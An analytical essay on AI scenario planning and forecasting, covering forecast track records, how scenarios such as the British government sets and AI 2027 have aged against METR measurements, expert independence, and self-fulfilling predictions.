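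Companies with more foresight than their markets required lost 6 percent of their market value on average, the worst result of any group. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such companies may fail to carry out or stick with their new ideas.

Good management might give a company both good foresight and good profits without one causing the other. Rohrbeck and Kum checked whether the two already went together in 2008 and found that the most profitable companies were less prepared than the least profitable. This makes it less likely that good management explains the whole result. However, companies at the bottom of their industry tend to move back towards the average anyway, and vigilant companies more often started at the bottom. This tendency could explain part of their rise, but not why they ended up above the average.

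Rohrbeck and Kum also treated any gap of more than 15 percent as significant, instead of calculating how easily chance could produce it. That matters because there were so few companies. In one comparison, a single company made up 5 percent of the vigilant group, so the group had about 20 members. The survey covered scouting teams, links to start-ups and much else, so it can't isolate the effect of scenarios.

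The researchers looked for causes by studying the companies that had risen or fallen as predicted. They found new products and early moves at the successful companies and missed opportunities at the others. But they already knew which companies had done well, which made it easy to find good foresight at those companies. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories extremely weak evidence for scenario planning and recommends careful study of failures. Studying a vigilant company that collapsed, or one that ignored the future and prospered, would have tested the theory more rigorously.

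### How forecasts about AI have turned out

People have graded *AI 2027*, but most scenarios make few claims precise enough to score. Forecasters have scored track records, although those on AI are short. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

One of the largest efforts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were equally accurate overall.

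Superforecasters and specialists both seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that then occurred, and specialists had given it 24.6 percent. These averages cover only what happened, so they can't show how often either group expected progress that never came.

The scores also do not settle the larger disagreement. In the same summary, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The two groups were equally accurate in their three-year forecasts, but their estimates for the rest of the century differ by a factor of eight and cannot be scored yet.

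In a newer survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
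| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% (24% with OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on mathematics and fairly well on software. Their largest proportional error was on public concern, which they put at more than three times its actual level. They forecast about half of the companies' actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They also underestimated the hacking score by 20 points. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at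 every task by 2030, so they were not sceptics. A health ministry that relied on their median forecast would have underestimated AI's hacking ability, which it most needed to watch.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act independently, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Using the simple Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst, the average is

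(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26.

Answering 50 percent every time would have earned a score of 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the results give no reason to think that success at predicting test scores carries over to predicting danger.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has a longer record. Since 2018 each edition has ended with predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, the report counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That makes 48 percent right, or 57 percent with half credit for those partly right. Predictions about what AI companies would do were the most accurate. Those about investment and geopolitics were the least accurate, though there were only four in each field. The report grades its own predictions, but it gives a reason for each verdict. Because the predictions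 carry no probabilities, readers cannot tell whether 48 percent is a good result, which depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

Many of the wrong predictions were premature. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The 2019 report marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction failed as a one-year forecast but would have made an excellent scenario, and a planner who dropped the idea because of the 2019 score would have been worse off than one who never saw the score.

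All these records cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. In horizon-scanning terms, they measure something like precision but not recall, because forecasters lose no points for a danger missing from the list. A team could score well on a hundred questions about what AI agents can do and still be surprised when hospitals close because nobody will insure them. Even a good question can go unanswered. The AI Digest survey asked about the danger of AI that persuades people, but OpenAI removed that category from its ratings during the year.

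### Using scenarios to find the questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock propose that planners use scenarios to find questions worth asking forecasters. The forecasters' answers then indicate which scenario the world is moving toward.

The ministry might start with two broad kinds of future, one in which freely downloadable models stay close behind the best and one in which they fall far behind. From these it draws a question: will a downloadable model break into a copy of a hospital network in a government test before the end of 2027? Its staff think the chance is 80 percent in the first kind of future and 20 percent in the second. Outside forecasters, who haven't read the scenarios, put it at 65 percent overall (all these figures are invented). If *w* is the probability of the first kind of future, then

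0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.65,

which gives *w* = 0.75. The forecasters have in effect put a 75 percent chance on the first kind of future without anyone asking them about it.

The test result then changes the estimate. A break-in is four times as likely in the first kind of future as in the second, so if one happens, the odds of the first kind rise from 3:1 to 12:1, or about 92 percent. If the deadline passes without one, they fall to 3:4, or about 43 percent.

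The calculation can also show that the ministry's scenarios need work. If the forecasters had said 90 percent, *w* would be 1.17, which is impossible. Either the staff's two figures would be wrong, or the forecasters would be thinking of a future the ministry had left out.

The staff's estimates of 80 and 20 percent are the weak point. People who have spent a week writing a scenario will find its consequences natural, and they may overestimate their probability for the same reason the analysts in Istanbul did. It would be safer to have a second group of forecasters estimate these figures from a two-line description of each future. The ministry also needs several questions that don't all depend on the same development, or it will count one piece of evidence many times.

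The experiments only indirectly support combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Mellers and colleagues tested scenario training and probability training separately in the first year of their contest, so no group received both. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still recommending that governments combine forecasting with scenario planning, and they expected this to need direction from senior officials.

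A fair test would randomly assign planning teams to use scenarios, forecasts or both, and have each team draft a plan for the same hospitals. People who hadn't seen any of the plans would then invent a dozen surprises. Judges who didn't know which team had written which plan would count how many surprises each plan could withstand.

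## How AI scenarios age as the technology moves

A test like that would take months, and AI would change while the teams were drafting their plans. Scenario writers have the same problem, because their work starts to go out of date when they settle their assumptions, long before anyone reads it.

### Sixfold growth in eight months

The METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites give a rough idea of the speed. The rise in task length from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 is a factor of 180. That is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios. At the average rate, the tasks grew over that time by a factor of

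2^(8 / 3.1) = 6.

A team that starts work when AI can manage a one-hour task will publish when AI can manage a six-hour one.

The start and end points of this calculation are both uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the 4-minute figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a year before the British date. Both dates can be right if no model did much better for a year, but the choice of date changes the average. Lee also notes that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how much these uncertainties affect the result.

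| Task length in February 2026 | If 4 minutes was the level in March 2024 | If 4 minutes was the level in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Doubles every 3.7 months; grows 4.5-fold in eight months | Doubles every 5.6 months; grows 2.7-fold |
| 12 hours | Doubles every 3.1 months; grows 6-fold | Doubles every 4.7 months; grows 3.3-fold |
| 66 hours | Doubles every 2.3 months; grows 11-fold | Doubles every 3.5 months; grows 4.8-fold |

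Lee's figures also show actual growth over eight months, from the 40-minute tasks OpenAI's o1 could do in December 2024 to the 3-hour tasks GPT-5 could do in August 2025, an increase of 4.5 times. Sixfold is therefore a fair round number for the drafting period, but threefold is also possible.

The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the 180-fold rise, the first factor of 7.5 (from 4 minutes to 30) fell within this easier range, and the remaining factor of 24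 (from 30 minutes to 12 hours) was harder to achieve.

The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. When METR's time-horizon estimate reached 16 hours in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, added that succeeding half the time is a low bar.

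The measure's success threshold is low for a hospital that wants AI to manage its drug orders, but an attacker who can try a hundred hospitals may accept a much lower success rate. The measure may therefore be a better guide to misuse than to useful work, at least where the attacker loses little from failed attempts.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A scenario's passages on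 hacking will therefore probably age faster than its passages on strategy or management.

### Two British editions

GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts might soon be out of date. The report is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it in full until April 2025. By then, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of Western costs, which the office later described as ending America's uncontested lead. The report covers existing AI only up to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and describes their abilities in planning, reasoning and mathematics as limited.

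The framework lasted better. The 2026 team reviewed the five critical uncertainties and kept them with small changes. Both editions also find that a few large companies are likely to dominate the most advanced AI, and that more capable systems are harder to evaluate. The first edition suggested three measures that would help in any scenario: reducing bias, teaching people to use AI well, and building international collaboration. These are still sensible, as is its question of whether the benefits of open models justify the risks.

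The team rewrote all the evidence and scenarios, and its key findings became graver. Its 2023 findings covered fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and beyond these the team said only that new risks could emerge. In 2026 it warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

The capability scale moved furthest.

| Capability score | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
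| 1 | Tools that improve gradually and answer requests under human supervision | AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at cybersecurity; teams of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work |
| 5 | An early form of general intelligence that sets its own goals | AI beats experts at nearly all mental work and produces breakthrough insights |

Even the lowest score now describes AI well beyond the systems of June 2026, so "AI 'Wild West'", which scored 3 on the old scale, would probably score below 1 on the new one. The average of the five capability scores fell from 3.6 to 2.6 between editions, while the office's expectations rose. A ministry that wants to compare editions, or to set a trigger at a certain score, needs the description of each score to stay the same.

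### The slow scenarios in late 2026

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows after 2028, and AI in 2030 is still limited in its ability to produce novel insights. At the bottom of the capability scale, AI supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself.

Mathematical results overtook this within five months. In October 2026, models from two companies disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

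The sentence describing AI as "limited at producing novel insights" needs changing, because a reader in June would not have thought it allowed for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of the scenarios could argue that the slow ones already allow AI to beat experts wherever results can be checked, and software can check a proof. Claude also worked with Alpöge on the Riemann proof, not alone. METR's November results on judgement fit the slow scenarios well.

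The rest of the Slow Burn scenario is still plausible. Hospitals could still use AI sparingly because of public opposition and unclear legal liability, even if AI has settled famous conjectures. Nobody can yet check whether progress slows after 2028. An official could update the scenario in an afternoon by rewriting the paragraph on capability and checking that the other paragraphs still follow from it.

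"AI Disappoints", its counterpart in the 2023 edition, can't be updated to fit what has happened since. In that scenario, AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors look for the next big thing. Investors might still leave, but the slow improvement didn't happen. A ministry that kept using the 2023 set would have four usable scenarios, none of them with low capability. When a technology moves quickly in one direction, the scenarios at one end of a set stop being plausible, so the set covers a narrower range as it ages.

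### What lasted from 2018 and 2021

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report by 26 researchers, looked about five years ahead. It warned that AI would make attacks cheaper, make new kinds of attack possible and change what a typical attack looks like. It illustrated the argument with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot slips in among identical robots at a finance ministry, does some cleaning, and explodes when it recognises the minister's face. In another, an administrator opens an infected brochure that software has tailored to her interest in model trains.

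The report came out four months before OpenAI's first GPT model, and its stories contain nothing like today's chatbots, which anyone can ask for help with almost anything. Its scenario of a robot killing a finance minister with a bomb has not happened. The personalised phishing attack in the model-train story would need little rewriting today. The warning about cheaper attacks has aged best. It fits what Britain's cyber agency described in November 2026, more than three years after the end of the five-year period the report covered.

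Daniel Kokotajlo made more precise claims in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", some of which can be checked by date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years up to early 2025. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda, which had not happened when *Introducing AI 2027* was published.

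The first two errors were in timing, as events moved faster than he expected. A planner who had used the post to prepare for export controls would have chosen the right subject but had about a year and a half less time than planned. The propaganda error is more serious because it might have led a government to prepare for the wrong threat.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, also helped write the sequel, so he had reason to be generous. There is also a selection effect, because many people published guesses about AI in 2021 and readers remember the post that turned out well. Its success shows that a detailed story about AI can stay useful for several years, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

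### How Kokotajlo's team built AI 2027

The sequel took longer to write than CFG's scenarios. Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024 and published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a small team that included the forecaster Eli Lifland. They extrapolated trends, ran war games, asked experts for comments and built numerical models of when AI would take over coding. They then wrote up the results as a story with dated events.

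In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents that are especially good at AI research. These agents help build better ones, and the process speeds up until AI passes human ability in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. China steals the leading model, and an arms race follows. In one ending, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks working through events in detail is worthwhile even if a particular version is unlikely.

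The story had aged before anyone outside the team could read it. Its timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when he started writing. By publication, his median for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. (The project is the group Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario.)

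Readers often confuse the most likely year for an event with the median, the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 percent over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

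In January 2026 newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new estimate of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. The project replied that such articles compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Its forecasts had become later, but this comparison made the scenario seem to have aged faster than it had.

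### Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each prediction they could measure, they calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, were supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent, roughly a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, a leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October.

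AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 percent of that predicted. This figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within each category first gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project preferred the lower range because it considers computing power less informative about progress. That is reasonable, but another team could have reported 84 percent from the same data.

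The authors used the pace to redate the story. An event that the story places *m* months after publication should come after *m* / 0.65 months instead. The rapid improvement from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing gives

21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027, for the start

33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029, for the end.

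They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Redating in this way assumes that events will happen in the same order and that only the speed is wrong. That assumption failed for "China Wakes Up", the part of the story in which the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power. The authors acknowledged in August 2026 that this did not seem to have happened. The fact that AI is improving at 75 percent of the expected speed cannot be used to predict when a government will make a decision. The race among American companies was also closer than the authors had imagined, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

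The authors graded their own work and admit that some of the descriptions they marked as correct were already true when they published. But they gave readers enough detail to dispute the grades, which few scenario teams do.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The project decided to revise its forecasts about once a quarter. The milestones in the table differ, so the dates do not form one continuous series.

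| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matches top experts at nearly all mental work | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | The same | Median December 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Several | Slightly earlier; reality at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace |
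| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's entire human research staff | Likely during 2027, according to all the forecasters |

The AI Futures Project reported the April change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which opens with a reminder that the team had promised to update its timelines in both directions.

The November change came from METR's study of Anthropic, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase in speed. If so, AI alone had made progress about

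1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times

as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Outsiders have several objections. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone can check the estimate. METR also relies on the company's cooperation for access. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but still puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at less than 50 percent.

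In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the underlying measurements, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. The length of task AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

The forecasters had already accepted part of this criticism. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a huge weakness of task length is that nobody knows what length would correspond to fully automated coding. They now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Earlier, after an outside critic examined their 2025 model, they had corrected mistakes and conceded that a graph they had publicised was not typical of the model's results.

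Naam's data and METR's estimate can both be right. Anthropic's models may be improving faster on well-defined tests while OpenAI's staff still have to break messy projects into short pieces. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data on its internal use. It matters more to planners that the same team's story went from well behind schedule to five months ahead on one important measure in nine months. A ministry that relaxed because of the January headlines would have had to reverse itself in November.

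### Ways to slow the ageing

One way to keep scenarios from dating is to describe outcomes instead of models. The 2026 British team focused on what people would still do better than AI in 2030, and the effects of this, instead of tracking individual AI systems. A passage about hospitals that can't work without AI stays relevant whichever company makes the best model. But vague outcomes last partly because no evidence can contradict them. "AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks" will be harder to grade than a test score of 85 percent. The best descriptions name no product and include a measurable effect, such as a week in which a third of hospitals cannot open their patient records.

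Rolling revision keeps the details current, but it is hard to keep up. The AI Futures Project published its second quarterly update late, in mid-August, because the team was busy with other publications. It then rushed the November update and warned that it might contain errors. A health ministry also can't redesign its backups every three months. It would make more sense to check the facts in each scenario every quarter and reconsider the choice of scenarios once a year, or sooner if one is no longer plausible.

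Faster drafting is a simpler improvement. If task length doubles every 3.1 months, it would grow sixfold before publication if the work took eight months, but only about 1.6-fold if it took two. The team would have less time for consultation, so it might reuse an existing set of uncertainties, as the British team did, and spend the two months on new evidence.

Public trackers show readers how far events have moved since publication. The AI Futures Project posts its grades in a spreadsheet and lets visitors change the assumptions of its model online. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but the results can be very sensitive. In the simplest version of the August model, if AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, full automation requires a factor of *U*, and the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

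*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. If AI currently speeds up programmers by only 4 percent, roughly the lower bound that Kokotajlo took from a METR study, the date becomes spring 2030.

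The full model gave similar dates whether the team based it on programmers' speed, task length or company revenue. The team took some encouragement from this but admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views. A tracker should therefore show the range of dates as well as the central one. When it introduces a new measure, it should also keep the old one for a while so that readers can distinguish a change in AI from a change in the measure.

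A scenario for 2028 is easier to keep accurate than one for 2035 because errors have less time to grow, and it suits decisions about software updates or emergency drills. However, a ministry that needs 18 months to install backups, or five years to train nurses, has to look further ahead. It could describe AI's abilities in detail for the next two years, and after that only their possible effects on hospitals. For the long term, Zvi advises that a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and should not fail if the crucial events come later.

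### Outdated details, useful structure

A scenario set with outdated details can still be useful if the questions it raises remain open. Much of the 2023 British set was useful in 2026 because planners still didn't know who would control the best AI or how well states would cooperate, and arguing about those questions in 2023 would have been good preparation. The 2018 report's argument about cheap attacks also remained useful.

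The structure of a scenario set can also go out of date. A team can check by scoring the present on each of the set's uncertainties, using the original descriptions. If the present lies beyond one end of a scale, any scenario at that end is obsolete. If two groups of officials now disagree about something that isn't on any of the scales, the set lacks an uncertainty. The British team found a missing uncertainty when it separated job losses from the use of AI. This is harder to fix than an outdated test score, because the team has to decide how the new uncertainty turns out in every scenario.

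The ministry could test its 2029 scenario by moving the attack from spring 2029 to spring 2027 and running the exercise again, since forecasts of AI milestones have moved by two or three years within one year. The shared password system would still be the weak point, and someone would still have to decide who may disconnect a hospital. But backups that take 18 months to install would be ready more than a year too late, even if the ministry ordered them in December 2026. The ministry would have to rely on what it could finish in a few months, such as separate passwords for the existing backups, printed contact lists and practice with paper records.

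## Who writes scenarios, and how scenarios affect events

Even scenarios with up-to-date facts can mislead a ministry. The writers may share an assumption that none of them questions, and readers may react in ways that cause or prevent the imagined events.

### Who the experts are

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose experts from academia, civil society and government to comment on its AI scenarios, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. An AI company's employees may gain if investors believe that AI will soon do most jobs, and lose if governments decide to restrict it. But they know things that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to consult them, as GO-Science did for its 2023 scenarios. CFG's rule allowed former employees, and one of its experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

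CFG says it consulted 20 experts but lists 18. Three work at CIGI, the think tank that co-hosted the Canadian workshop, and two of them wrote the workshop report. Two work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Two have worked at Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, and three are CFG's own senior fellows. CFG also thanks Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, for contributing several experts but lists nobody from it, which may explain the missing names.

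More than half of the listed experts therefore have ties to just four organisations. When experts share training, friends and reading, they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* experts each estimate a number, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 18 experts and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), this comes to 18 / 6.1, or about 3. Adding more people from the same circle can never raise it above 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. If the 18 came from three unconnected circles of six, they would be worth about 7. CFG's experts commented on drafts instead of estimating numbers, but a similar problem arises, because nobody points out an omission that everyone has made.

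Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, commented on CFG's scenarios and gave feedback on the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power to set upper limits for its own. All three works treat the automation of AI research as a possible turning point. This view may well be right, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if the writers had not consulted the same people.

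These experts do disagree about a lot. Sarma and colleagues also thank Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of rapid change, and report that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Shared assumptions may have more influence on which questions a set of scenarios covers. CFG left job losses off its list of nine factors and treated an economic crisis as an outside shock that would make AI harder to fund. None of the nine covers a crisis that AI causes by putting people out of work, a scenario that an investment research firm later made famous.

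Independence is also a problem for the measurements that scenario writers use. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed did not know this until the day OpenAI announced the results for its o3 model. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their own report, and readers can't easily tell whether that affected the text.

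### How gloomy a set should be

GO-Science left largely favourable scenarios out of its 2023 set, which makes sense for a stress test because officials learn little about a plan's weaknesses from a world where everything goes well. It separately described a positive future for officials to aim at.

One reason to include a favourable scenario is that caution can also be a mistake. If the health ministry bans AI agents from hospitals and the agents turn out to be safe, patients miss out on better care, and a set with only bad futures can't show that loss. Members of the public in GO-Science's research found AI's risks easier to imagine than its main benefits, so readers may need more help to picture the benefits.

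The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 for balance, but the scenario is still useful for finding weaknesses. In it, wages rise and public services improve, but many workers' skills decline, data centres can't meet demand, and nobody can confirm that countries are following the safety standards. Although the science and technology department, which helped produce the set, also promotes AI in Britain, the set includes Take-Off, which is as alarming as anything in the 2023 edition.

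One way to check a set of scenarios for balance is to see whether it includes at least one future in which doing too little would be the mistake and one in which doing too much would be. This is more useful than counting good and bad scenarios, because equal numbers would not make the set balanced.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The chip industry turned his observation into a plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. They think AI forecasts can work the same way. Predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, while predictions of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent.

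Predictions of an arms race could also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments would each start a secret AI project if they expected the other to do so, and that the chance of a race is 10 percent if officials think it unlikely and 90 percent if they think it likely (these figures are invented). A writer who convinces the officials either way will probably be right, so we can't tell from the outcome which of two opposing writers understood the situation better.

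Other warnings defeat themselves. Suppose an attack on hospitals has a 40 percent chance if nobody prepares, and the government prepares more when a forecaster publishes a higher probability. If the forecaster publishes *q*, the chance falls to

0.4 × (1 − 0.75*q*).

Publishing a forecast of 40 percent will lower the chance to 28 percent and make the forecaster seem to have exaggerated. Only a forecast of 31 percent remains correct after publication, but it understates the danger of doing nothing. The ban on Arctic fishing that followed the conservationists' warning may be a real example.

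Writers can reduce the confusion by saying what would happen if nobody acted. The British scenario sets do this in part, by leaving out only new UK policy. If the UK then acts and the harm never comes, the scenario isn't wrong, although nobody can prove that the policy prevented the harm.

### The influence of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to *AI 2027* within weeks of its release in April 2025, and its team gave talks about it, including one at OpenAI. In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the readership of *AI 2027* in the millions by 2026.

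Vice President JD Vance soon told the same interviewer, in The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, that he had read the scenario. When the conversation turned to whether the United States could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

Critics worry about this reaction. In *AI 2027*, a race leads companies to build AI that people can't control, but a reader may conclude that the real danger is losing the race. If enough officials draw that conclusion, the scenario could encourage what it warns against. But Vance's answer is poor evidence that this has happened, because the United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Vance had criticised the emphasis on AI safety in a Paris speech two months before *AI 2027* came out.

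Campaigners have used *AI 2027* to argue for more caution. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* linked it to the group's call for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. Kokotajlo's team has since published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree on a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as what the team thinks should happen. If governments followed such a plan, the team would get the outcome it wanted, and *AI 2027* would look badly wrong as a forecast.

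### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI agents have replaced software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. The economy still produces a great deal, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and never reaches consumers, which Citrini and Shah call "ghost GDP" (Fortune, 2026). Borrowers with excellent credit histories then lose their salaries and default on their mortgages.

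The next day, the S&P 500 fell by more than 1 percent and the Dow Jones index by 1.7 percent, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). Shares in Visa, Mastercard, DoorDash and other companies named in the scenario fell sharply. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

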